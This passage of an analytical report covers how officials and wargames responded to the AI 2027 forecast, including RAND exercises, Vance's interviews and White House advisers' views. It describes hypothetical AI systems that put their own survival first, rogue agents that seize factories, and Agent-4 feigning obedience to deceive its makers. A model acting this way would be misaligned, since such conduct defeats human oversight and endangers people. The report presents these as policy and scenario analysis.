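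Later advocates have more clearly emphasized the warning. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* lists a second interview between Frazier and Kokotajlo, this time about Plan A. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* asks Congress to address automated AI research, which it describes as a potential threat to the world.

Private briefings are the hardest route to trace, because participants rarely publish what they said. A forum at the Capitol in September 2025 was an exception. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. That same week, a researcher leaving Anthropic had publicly warned that AI companies were building systems they couldn't control. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said it was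 the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That was his impression rather than a count, but if it's even roughly right, few members of Congress had learned about automated AI research directly from the people who study it, although AI 2027 had been out for 17 months.

### A wargame built on AI 2027

Wargames offer somewhat better evidence than interviews because players have to recommend something and defend it in front of colleagues. In an interview, a politician can just say that he takes both safety and China seriously.

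According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Players have included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Eight to fourteen people play for four hours, starting in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China is running a stolen copy. The team picked that date because it is the last point in the scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction.

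Every player in the game begins with a close Chinese rival, while whether the AI is misaligned depends partly on luck. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen people in which Steven Adler played the AI. One person played the President, another his chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to find out what his AI valued, and learned that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. Rolling for the AI's values is a clever way to teach the warning about misalignment, because the other players can't assume that the AI is on their side.

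The AI Futures Project reports that most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always happen, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. In some, the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company takes over. The team gives no counts and doesn't separate the congressional staffers' actions from everyone else's. Adler claims in his title that he changed his mind, which is the kind of evidence that matters here. However, he already agreed with the team that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so his experience doesn't show how the game would affect a skeptical staffer.

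### RAND's loss-of-control exercise

RAND has run more exercises of this kind. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs in about a year, covering nine AGI crises, with more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Each run lasts two hours, which implies about 700 seats, or an average of 13 to 14 players per run.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that they ran Robot Insurgency, a scenario about loss of control, four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The runs show how some officials reacted to the kind of danger that AI 2027 describes, but not what anyone learned from AI 2027 itself, because RAND didn't base the scenario on it.

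The players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the President on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones and robots, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking control of factories, and nobody knows their goals.

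| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the last run. The officials came from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and some of the former officials had been deputy secretaries. Smith and colleagues first looked for people whose offices dealt with AI. They then added people who worked at agencies with security responsibilities, had shown an interest in AI, or were recommended by other guests or RAND's AI experts. Officials who think the subject is science fiction were therefore less likely to take part.

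The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places like the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They didn't think the United States could do both at once. In all four runs, players said cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wished they had set up a back channel to Beijing beforehand.

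The RAND game is weaker evidence than it first appears that officials can take in the loss-of-control warning. Even players who spend their careers planning against China wanted to cooperate with it once the AI was the enemy, but they knew from the game's premise that an AI had definitely escaped. They never had to decide whether to stop, and give up an American lead, on circumstantial evidence, which is the hard decision in AI 2027.

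The players also kept some of their habits. They worried that China or other countries would take advantage of the crisis and asked for ways to deter them. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need more AI for cyberdefense and wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during an attack.

To measure all this, Smith and colleagues had a notetaker write down the discussion, and RAND analysts reviewed the notes for the judgments that seemed to matter most. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asked players to look back at their first decisions, but the published method doesn't include a questionnaire on their views before and after the game. The team had also chosen to "lean into" loss of control when it designed the game. Its funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on dangers from AI, though RAND says that donors have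 no influence over its findings.

### Games that start with China

Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, gets closer to the choice between the two messages. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report six runs of it in *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

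The game opens with a Chinese sprint, but not all the players wanted to race. Those who thought the danger to humanity mattered less than falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed up American progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to risk some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to skip its normal procedures.

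This is probably the most useful result from any of these games, because people who faced the same crisis drew opposite conclusions from it, as readers of AI 2027 could. Still, Predd and colleagues describe a pattern in what players argued, and the causation could run in either direction. Some players may have wanted to compete with China for other reasons and played down the danger because it was inconvenient.

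Intelligence Rising, an older tabletop game, is mainly about the race between countries and between AI companies. Its facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them they had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players raced even though the designers had built the game to show the dangers of racing. One session this small doesn't prove much, especially since a game about a race gives players a reason to race.

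In July 2026, serving members of Congress played a different game, a closed-door exercise run by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China. In it, China had an AI as capable as Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that the exercise centered on a crisis over Taiwan. In the published outline, China surrounds the island with a huge military exercise in the summer of 2027, and Chinese hackers are suspected of targeting American ports, railways and airports. Members had to decide which networks to defend first, and whether moving troops would deter China or make things worse.

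AI is mostly a weapon in this game. Attackers use it to interfere with shipping routes and spread false information, and in the last part they trick an American AI system into following malicious instructions. None of the published material mentions an AI with goals of its own. Afterwards Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' side of the exercise, said it was time to "gain a decisive American lead in the AI race". He is unlikely to have learned about loss of control from a game that left it out, and he may already have held this view. The organizers sent reporters out before play began, so the public doesn't know what the members chose.

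Many other exercises for officials did not directly concern either message. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises about viruses designed with AI, which involved 119 people, including senior officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials faced a cyber crisis in which criminals misused an AI that their own government had paid for. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a day of scenarios with the office that supports the prime minister (CIGI, *AI National Security Scenarios*). By 2026, an official who mentioned an "AI crisis exercise" might have meant one about a pandemic, a cyber crisis or a war over Taiwan.

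### How to test whether the framing matters

None of these accounts includes a measurement of officials' views before and after they read AI 2027. Researchers could design a good test without much difficulty by randomly assigning congressional staffers to read a page about the theft and the two-month lead, a page about Agent-4 and the failed safety checks, or nothing. All the staffers would answer the same questions beforehand and again a few weeks later, such as whether the United States should pause a suspect AI if China hadn't agreed to pause too. Because the groups would be assigned at random, differences between them would probably come from the pages rather than from what the staffers already believed.

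Researchers would have trouble recruiting enough people for this test. Suppose 50 percent of the staffers who read the page about the theft would support the pause, compared with 60 percent of those who read about Agent-4. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or 780 in total. Congress has only 535 voting members, so the test would be too small even if all of them took part. There are enough staffers, but those who agreed to take part would probably be the ones already interested in AI.

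A survey of the general public could easily reach those numbers, and would show whether voters respond more to the race or to the danger, which politicians care about. But unlike a voter answering a survey, a member of Congress who supports a pause has to explain that position to party leaders, donors or the Pentagon.

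## What did Vice President Vance take from AI 2027?

In an interview at the American embassy in Rome in May 2025, Vice President Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027 but had not listened to the podcast about it. The interview was published as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), and most of the hour went to religion, immigration and trade. Vance's worries about AI, the question of a pause and his remarks about the Pope together take up about four and a half minutes. People have drawn opposite conclusions from those minutes, so the order and wording of what he said matter.

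### The exchange in Rome

Vance and Douthat met the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural mass. The new Pope had named himself after Leo XIII, who had worked on a Catholic response to industrialization, and had said he was thinking about a response to AI. Douthat used this to turn the conversation to AI, and asked how likely it was to bring a profound economic revolution while Vance and Donald Trump were in office. He then mentioned that the show's last guest had been "making prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom", and asked how much Vance worried about the downsides, "not even on the apocalyptic scale" but in the way people respond to feeling obsolete.

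Vance started with jobs, and he was optimistic about them. He said that people in the 1970s had predicted cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers now than when the machine appeared, doing slightly different and more productive work. Douthat pointed out that this assumed fairly slow change compared with what others were predicting, and Vance agreed that he expected relatively slow change. He thought truck drivers, for example, might sleep more, spend more of their time on the last mile of a delivery and earn higher wages.

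Vance worried about nearly everything outside the economy. He said young people weren't dating, and he feared that millions of teenagers would talk to chatbots designed to give them a dopamine rush. Ordinary people might then seem unsatisfying, because they have wants and needs of their own. On defense and technology, he worried that cybersecurity could soon disappear, leaving no bank account safe, and that AI could cause strange events in space that left communications systems hostile or useless.

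Vance told Douthat that he was worried about this stuff and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He said he hadn't listened to the podcast, "but", and Douthat interrupted to say that anyone who had read the paper had the gist. Vance never finished the sentence. He may have been about to say what he thought of AI 2027, or only that he meant to listen later.

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the American government could take a pause if AI "seems to be getting out of control in some way". He set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He began to explain why a pause might be hard, "for the reasons you've described, the arms race component", though Vance hadn't described an arms race in any of his answers about AI.

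Vance replied that it was a good question and that he didn't know. Part of the problem, he said, was whether China would pause too if America did. If it didn't, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He said the American government isn't equipped to give full moral leadership through the changes AI will bring, but the Catholic Church is, and he prayed that Pope Leo would take up the challenge.

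These words come from a machine transcript of the audio and the *Times*'s edited text. The transcript can contain mistakes and doesn't label the speakers. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the edited text at length in *AI #117*, a weekly newsletter, the day after the episode came out. The two versions agree on the substance, but in the machine transcript Vance says Americans would be "all sort of enslaved", which is a little less stark than the edited text. Only the edited text makes clear that Douthat brought up the arms race.

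### The podcast Vance skipped

Vance never named AI 2027 or Kokotajlo. The evidence that he meant AI 2027 is an episode published six days earlier, Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario. The word "paper" doesn't quite describe a website with two endings, but nothing else by Kokotajlo fits as well, and Mowshowitz took it for granted that Vance meant AI 2027.

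The episode is still useful for judging Vance's answer, because it contains both messages and shows where one gives way to the other. Douthat had called the arms race crucial to the scenario, and Kokotajlo explained it by imagining two countries with superintelligence. One keeps it locked up, while the other uses it throughout its economy and military. After a year or so, he said, the second would completely dominate the first. He said that if America stopped and China didn't, the best products would be Chinese, fleets of drones could destroy the American Air Force, and new weapons might shoot down American nuclear missiles.

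At that point Kokotajlo paused to say that he was forecasting this, not recommending it, and that it would be quite bad for humanity. Douthat replied, "We haven't even gotten to the part that's really bad for humanity yet."

Kokotajlo explained misalignment by comparing an AI to a call center worker, who seems to want to solve the customer's problem but may care more about avoiding blame, depending on what his pay rewards. He then described the warning signs and AI 2027's race ending, in which a quick fix only hides the problem.

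Kokotajlo's example of America stopping alone is very close to what Vance said in Rome, but Vance said he hadn't listened to the episode. He could have got the idea from AI 2027 itself, which includes a line about a one-sided pause handing China "control over the future". He could also have thought of it himself, since it is an obvious worry for someone who already sees China as a rival. He didn't repeat the second half of Kokotajlo's account, in which the country that keeps going loses control of its own AI.

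### Did he hear only the race?

SE Gyges thought the exchange showed that AI 2027 had failed completely with Vance, if it was meant to make officials take a pause seriously rather than see one as a danger to America in a race with China. Gyges's wider critique of the scenario blames its thriller plot.

Vance's answer about a pause gives this reading some support. China is the only drawback or obstacle he names, and he doesn't mention AIs that deceive their makers or design their own successors. His wording also supports it. Earlier in the conversation he had twice used "mediated" for things that happen by means of technology, such as loneliness and the trouble in space, so "P.R.C.-mediated A.I." most naturally means AI through which Beijing rules other people, rather than AI that has escaped Beijing's control. Neither ending of AI 2027 includes the outcome he feared. DeepCent's AI betrays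 the Chinese government in one and helps kill nearly everyone in the other. Vance may have doubted those endings or forgotten them.

It is harder to show that he had absorbed *only* the race. Vance talked about tellers, truckers, teenagers, bank accounts and satellites, but China came up as a rival in AI only after Douthat had mentioned the arms race in a question. Vance mentioned the paper right after cybersecurity and space, which suggests that he connected it with those dangers. Douthat had also steered away from catastrophe twice, once by asking about worries short of the apocalypse and once by ruling out Skynet. Vance was following his host's lead, so he probably would have said little about AI killing everyone, whatever he had read. His silence about misalignment is therefore weaker evidence than Gyges claims.

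### Did he take a pause seriously?

A commenter who replied to Gyges thought this reading of Vance was uncharitable. Given Washington's habit of competing with China, the commenter found it remarkable that a Vice President could even conceive of a pause because AI might escape human control. The commenter thought that Vance's not dismissing the idea at once suggested he had some real understanding of the danger.

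But Douthat introduced both the pause and the loss of control in his question, and Vance only declined to reject them. Douthat had also asked whether the government was *capable* of pausing, not whether it should. An official can honestly not know whether the government could pause, even if he would never want it to. Vance was also having a relaxed conversation with a man he later called a good friend, and politicians seldom tell a friendly interviewer that they would refuse to stop a machine that was out of control.

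Still, his hesitation is some evidence that he took the concern seriously. If he had thought that talk of losing control was foolish, he could have said so without losing support among his own voters. Instead, he called it a good question and gave a reason why it was hard to answer.

Mowshowitz, who had expected much worse, went further and took Vance's answer as an "opening bid", which he paraphrased as Vance being willing to pause if necessary and if China did too. Mowshowitz also thought America might be in a strong enough position to pause anyway, as it is in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

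The paraphrase adds something that Vance didn't say. He said that pausing alone might be disastrous, which doesn't imply that he would agree to pause together with China. He also called the question about China "part of" the difficulty, so he may have other objections, such as the cost to American companies or doubts about whether inspections would work.

However, people who are asked about an obstacle usually name the one that bothers them most, and a verified pause on both sides would remove the one Vance named. He also raised it as a question and didn't claim that China would refuse. Douthat didn't ask whether Vance would support a pause if inspectors could confirm that China had stopped, because he had already said he was on his last question about the subject. The answer would have settled much of this dispute.

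Vance's remarks about the Pope don't fit well with an opening bid. When asked what the government could do, he said it wasn't equipped to provide moral leadership and that he hoped the Church would. The Church might persuade people that a pause is right, but it can't switch off chips or send inspectors to Chinese datacenters, so someone in Vance's position would have to do that.

### What he believed already

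A simpler explanation is that Vance answered with things he had been saying before AI 2027 existed. His first big policy speech as Vice President was at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about seven weeks before the scenario came out. There he argued that excessive regulation could hold back the technology, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He also warned other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology would mean chaining their countries to an authoritarian master. Three months later, in Rome, he used nearly the same image when he spoke of his fear of being enslaved to Chinese AI.

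Vance's answer about jobs also predated AI 2027. In March 2025, at the American Dynamism Summit, a gathering of technology investors and founders in Washington, he used the example of cash machines and bank tellers to argue that new technology makes workers more productive. In Rome he introduced the tellers as "the example I always give".

His optimism about jobs is also hard to reconcile with AI 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives well before the Trump administration's term ends, and new jobs don't help displaced workers because the AIs can do those too. Mowshowitz makes this objection to the bank teller example, which he calls a "zombie argument". He says the argument works for a while, as it did with cash machines, but fails once AI takes the jobs that people were supposed to move into. A reader who accepted even a slower version of the forecast couldn't easily tell Douthat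 that change would be relatively slow. Either Vance didn't believe the dates in AI 2027, or he hadn't connected them with the question about jobs.

His two answers also assume different speeds of AI progress. If AI changes the world slowly, a pause of a few months would do America little harm, because it would have years to catch up. For a pause to end with Americans enslaved to Chinese AI, progress has to be so fast that a small delay decides the outcome. AI 2027 describes progress that fast, so perhaps Vance took from it how high the stakes of a race could be. But people who compete with China often talk about falling behind as if it were permanent, whether or not they expect a takeoff.

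The simplest explanation accounts for most of what Vance said in Rome, including his remarks about bank tellers, his fear of Beijing and the lack of any account of misalignment, but it doesn't explain his tone. He had dismissed concerns about safety in Paris, but in Rome he volunteered that he was worried, listed dangers that had nothing to do with regulation, and admitted that he didn't know whether the government could stop an AI that was getting out of control. AI 2027 may have contributed to that change, but so may the setting, since Vance had met the Pope that day and talked to him about young people and technology.

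### After Rome

Vance's next appearances add little. In July 2025 he joined the hosts of the All-In technology podcast at an event called Winning the AI Race. Speak's *Winning the AI Race* lists AI policy and technology competition with China among the episode's topics, which reflects what the hosts wanted to discuss. In June 2026 Douthat interviewed Vance again, in *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, about a peace deal with Iran, Vance's new book on his faith and his disagreements with the Pope. AI didn't come up, and both men used the word "misalignment" only when talking about diplomacy.

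In another interview in mid-2026, with the conservative host Michael Knowles, Vance separated good uses of AI from bad ones. He listed curing disease as good, and pornography, the exploitation of children and the concentration of power in large technology companies as bad, according to The Daily Wire's *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision*. AI 2027 also warns that a small group could end up controlling the AIs. But suspicion of big technology companies was common among populist Republicans long before, so Vance's remark is weak evidence that the scenario influenced him.

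In early September 2026, Vance told a podcast that he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around AI, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*. By the middle of the month, he was asking why AI companies wanted the government to regulate them. The Indian news agency IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep America ahead of China. Asked about a pause, he again pointed to the race with China, the same objection he had raised in Rome sixteen months earlier. If his answer in Rome was an opening bid, he doesn't seem to have followed it with a public proposal to Beijing.

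That month he also told AI developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." This is the closest he has come to asking anyone to halt. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, an opinion piece in Salon, Galbraith (2026) calls the Vice President's half-skeptical stance on AI an act that other Republicans could copy as they look beyond Trumpism. Voters' worries about AI do give a politician thinking about the 2028 election a reason to sound worried, but that doesn't show he is insincere. A more practical weakness is that the remark leaves each company to decide whether it is building a monster. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders can't tell whether they are, and they have strong reasons to hope they aren't.

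### Loss of control in his own words

A few days later Vance did talk about losing control of AI. The conservative host Steve Deace had asked him about people's feeling that AI was being thrust on them, mentioning datacenters, land use and jobs, and had added that nobody wanted China to dictate the technology. Vance first addressed electricity bills, then said that these tools had to stay subservient to human operators. Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026) quotes him as saying he got "a little worried" when technology companies said, "We've lost control. We can no longer control these tools."

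Vance's answer to Deace is better evidence of what he took from AI 2027 than anything he said in Rome, because he raised the loss of control himself. Deace's question mentioned China but not losing control, and in the published remarks Vance didn't discuss China. In Rome, Douthat had brought up both control and the arms race.

Vance was describing what companies had said, though, and his remedy was to hold them accountable rather than give them regulatory protection. That works for ordinary failures. If a company's product causes a crash, the victims can sue, the company pays, and the next product is safer. Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover is different. In 2025 he agreed with Douthat that people are much better at regulating problems that have already happened, but said that for this problem, "by the time it's already happened, it's too late". Nobody can sue the owner of an AI that has taken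 over. The threat of lawsuits could still make a company more careful beforehand, if its leaders believe the danger is real and expect the courts to still exist afterwards.

A week after the Deace interview, Vance dismissed the fear that AI would become a force like Skynet, seize nuclear weapons and unleash killer robots, but warned that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). His remarks suggest that he accepts that companies can lose control of their systems, as they had told him, but rejects the catastrophe that AI 2027 predicts would follow. These positions are consistent, since an AI could escape its makers' control without conquering anyone. His worry about cybersecurity has changed least. He raised it in Rome, just before he mentioned the paper, and was still raising it sixteen months later.

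AI 2027 probably isn't the main reason Vance began to talk about control. He had already read it by May 2025, and he didn't talk that way then. By September 2026, AI companies had begun describing such problems themselves. Reading the scenario might have prepared him to take their statements seriously, but he hasn't said so in any of these interviews.

Vance kept up his message about competition with China. When reporters in Ohio asked him about the chip company Nvidia in November 2026, he called its chips an important part of "staying ahead" in the superintelligence "arms race with China" and said they must not fall into the wrong hands (Gooding, *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales*). In Rome, Douthat had used the phrase "arms race" before Vance did.

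After the midterm elections that month, Vance spoke to students at Samford University in Alabama. He was more pessimistic about jobs than in 2025, when he had expected truck drivers to get more sleep and better pay. Robots wouldn't take all the jobs, he said, but they could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to a Russian report, AiF's *Вэнс*. He also said superintelligence could bring great prosperity or extreme inequality, depending on what Americans decided. Vance had already read AI 2027 when he gave his more optimistic view in 2025, so the scenario is unlikely to have caused the change.

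He also told the students that superintelligence would be "just fine", provided that "man must be in control of the robots, not the other way around". The New Republic reports that he based this on the book of Genesis, in which God gives man dominion over the earth, and that he dwelt on the danger of robots taking away free speech. Almost everyone in AI 2027 would agree with him that humans should be in control. OpenBrain's leaders and the President want to be in control, and in the race ending they believe they are, but they mistakenly trust an AI that has learned to look obedient. Vance hasn't said publicly how anyone would detect an AI that was only pretending to obey.

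## How did the rest of the Trump administration respond to forecasts of a fast takeoff?

Vance left open whether AI could get out of control, but in 2025 two of his White House colleagues rejected the forecast behind that worry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, said much the same about predictions that AI would soon match humans in general ability.

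An official who doesn't expect a takeoff may want the same policies as one who expects it and wants America to win. Both will probably oppose a pause, for example. But different evidence would change their minds. Signs that AI was speeding up AI research should worry the skeptic, but they would probably make the official who already expects a takeoff want to go faster. To support a pause, that official would need evidence that a country that rushed to win would lose control of its AI, or a reliable way to check that China had paused too.

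### Sacks and Krishnan after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people had expected a bigger improvement. Sacks posted his view on X that Saturday, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The economics blog Marginal Revolution approvingly reprinted the full post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

"The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. In those narratives, the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing in different things. He argued that companies couldn't keep overtaking one another if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff.

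That is a good argument that no company had achieved a takeoff by August 2025, but AI 2027 doesn't forecast one that early. In its scenario, AI makes research only 1.5 times faster in early 2026, and the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Since the multiplier applies to only about half of progress, a company at 1.5x advances about 1.25 times as fast overall as a rival with no AI help, and gains one month on it after four months. In practice the gain would be smaller, because rivals use AI too, and it would be hard to see in a table of test scores.

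Seeing closely matched models in August 2025 should have barely changed anyone's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff. Suppose an official thought there was a 20 percent chance of a takeoff in 2027, and that closely matched models were 90 percent likely if the takeoff was coming and 95 percent likely if it wasn't. After seeing them, he should have lowered his estimate to about 19 percent.

Sacks also admitted that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He rejected the forecast on the evidence he had but didn't rule it out.

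Sacks was also encouraged by a prediction from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, whom he quotes in Marginal Revolution's copy of the post. Srinivasan expected a balance of power among many combinations of humans and AI rather than one AI that kills everyone. This would be reassuring if the different AIs kept each other in check, but in AI 2027's race ending, the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned and make a bargain with each other. Sacks also noted that models still couldn't set their own objectives and needed people to prompt them and check their work. That was true of most AI products in 2025, but AI 2027's Agent-4 doesn't choose its goals either, since they come from its training.

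Sacks shared one fear with Kokotajlo and colleagues. He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power, which he associated with censorship. The committee in AI 2027's slowdown ending is an alliance of that kind.

The post mentions winning the AI race twice. Sacks thought five American companies competing at the frontier would help America win, though he didn't expect the winner to get a superintelligence. He seems to have seen the race as a contest over markets, technology and influence, which gave him reason to compete regardless of AI 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the race, and that he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up on AI dominance.

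Krishnan was blunter, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) replied that this depends on what "imminent" means. He thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if the word meant within six months or perhaps a year. But he argued that governments plan over several years, and that one couldn't conclude from GPT-5 that AGI was that far away. He compared the claim to hearing in 1906 that the risk of a great war was growing, and concluding in 1911 that the warning had been false.

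Mowshowitz also quoted Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as saying that GPT-5 was overhyped but roughly on trend. This is probably the best reply to Krishnan, because most takeoff forecasts start by extending the trend, and a model that lands on it can't refute them. But Mowshowitz went too far when he said that Krishnan's view seemed to be an official White House position. Social media posts by two advisers don't commit the government to a position, and Vance had told Douthat only three months earlier that he was worried.

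### The AI Action Plan

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July 2025, about two weeks before GPT-5 came out, set out the administration's official position. Sacks was one of its three signatories. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who spent several months that year as a White House adviser, helped draft it.

The plan's title emphasizes competition, and its text describes a race for global dominance in AI. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure such as datacenters and power, and diplomacy and security. It recommends removing regulations, exporting American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly.

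The AI Action Plan can be explained without any takeoff scenario. Trump ordered it in January 2025, more than two months before AI 2027 came out, and his order already made American dominance in AI the goal.

The plan comes closest to the loss-of-control warning in a short passage on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It acknowledges that nobody understands well how the most advanced systems work internally, and that their developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends a research program on all three subjects, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

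OpenBrain has the same problem with Agent-3, but the Action Plan gives a different reason for concern. The armed forces can't safely use an AI where lives are at stake if they can't predict what it will do. A general who wanted a reliable targeting system would support this research without having considered that an AI might deceive its makers.

The plan's passages on evaluation also focus mostly on dangers from people who misuse AI or from foreign governments. They call for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to examine the most advanced models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also call for tests of Chinese models for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence.

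The Action Plan encourages automated laboratories in fields like chemistry and biology, but it doesn't mention automating AI research itself. It doesn't forecast a takeoff or argue against one. Someone who accepted even a slow version of AI 2027 would surely have wanted the government to track how much research the companies were handing over to their models, since the forecast depends on it.

The plan is therefore better evidence that the people who wrote it hadn't accepted the forecast than that they had accepted it and chosen to race. The plan is still useful to people who believe the warning, because interpretability research helps regardless of why the government funds it.

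### When the forecasters changed their dates

Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their dates later. They now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s rather than in 2027, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarizing a report in the *Guardian*, presented this as an expert revising his estimate of when AI might end the world, although the new forecast didn't include a date for humanity's destruction.

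Skeptics could easily take this as an admission that AI 2027 had failed. Kokotajlo put it more mildly on X, saying that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, but that the team's estimates had already been later than 2027 when it was published and were now a little later still. The forecast had slipped by several years for readers who had taken 2027 as the expected date, but by less for those who knew it was only the single most likely year.

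Antena 3's account describes researchers drawing lessons from the forecast's revision, but no White House official using it. Malcolm Murray, an expert on risk management, said that many others had also pushed their dates back as they realized how uneven AI's abilities were, and that the inertia of the real world would delay any complete transformation of society. Sacks and Krishnan had rejected the forecast months earlier, so the revision can't explain their views.

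The team then shortened its estimates in April 2026 and again in August. To be consistent, anyone who relaxed in January because the forecasters had become less worried about the near future should have become more worried by the end of the summer. In their reported remarks from 2026, officials haven't cited the shorter estimates either.

A forecast can also move to a later date without the takeoff becoming slower. In AI 2027, superintelligence follows the superhuman coder by nine months. The January dates are roughly one to four years apart, depending on what "early 2030s" means, though they are separate estimates, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the speed of takeoff. That is slower, but it could still be too fast for a government that starts negotiating with China only once the coder exists.

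The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argues that moderate changes in such dates shouldn't affect policy much. He thinks people should do much the same things whether the median forecast for AGI is six years away or fifteen. But if the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rises from 20 percent to 50 percent, he thinks strategy should change substantially. That probability would be more useful to a policymaker than the year in the forecasters' title.

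### The order on testing

By the spring of 2026 the administration had become more worried, mainly about hacking. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that officials who had wanted to leave the companies alone recognized the danger in April, when they learned what Anthropic's model Mythos could do in a cyberattack. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a Council interview recorded that June, he calls the resulting policy chaotic.

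Mallaby met with administration officials, who gave him "a whole story about how we have to stay ahead of China". He complained that they had nothing to say about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models. He doesn't defend AI 2027, because he believes slow adoption by companies and armies will matter more than who first builds the smartest model. His account is good evidence of what officials chose to emphasize with him, but he was focused on their silence about misuse and doesn't report whether anyone asked them about losing control of AI.

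In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced AI models and gave the government early access to those with advanced cyber capabilities. A week earlier, he had withdrawn the order at the last minute. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived it. Sacks had led the attempts to stop the order, and afterwards tried to present it as a win.

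Ball had left the government by then. He called the order a fairly major win for the safety camp within the administration and thought it was a mistake. He feared it would lead to companies needing a license to build models, and he objected that the administration was keeping the details secret. Both objections are about government power, and someone could make them whether or not they expected a takeoff.

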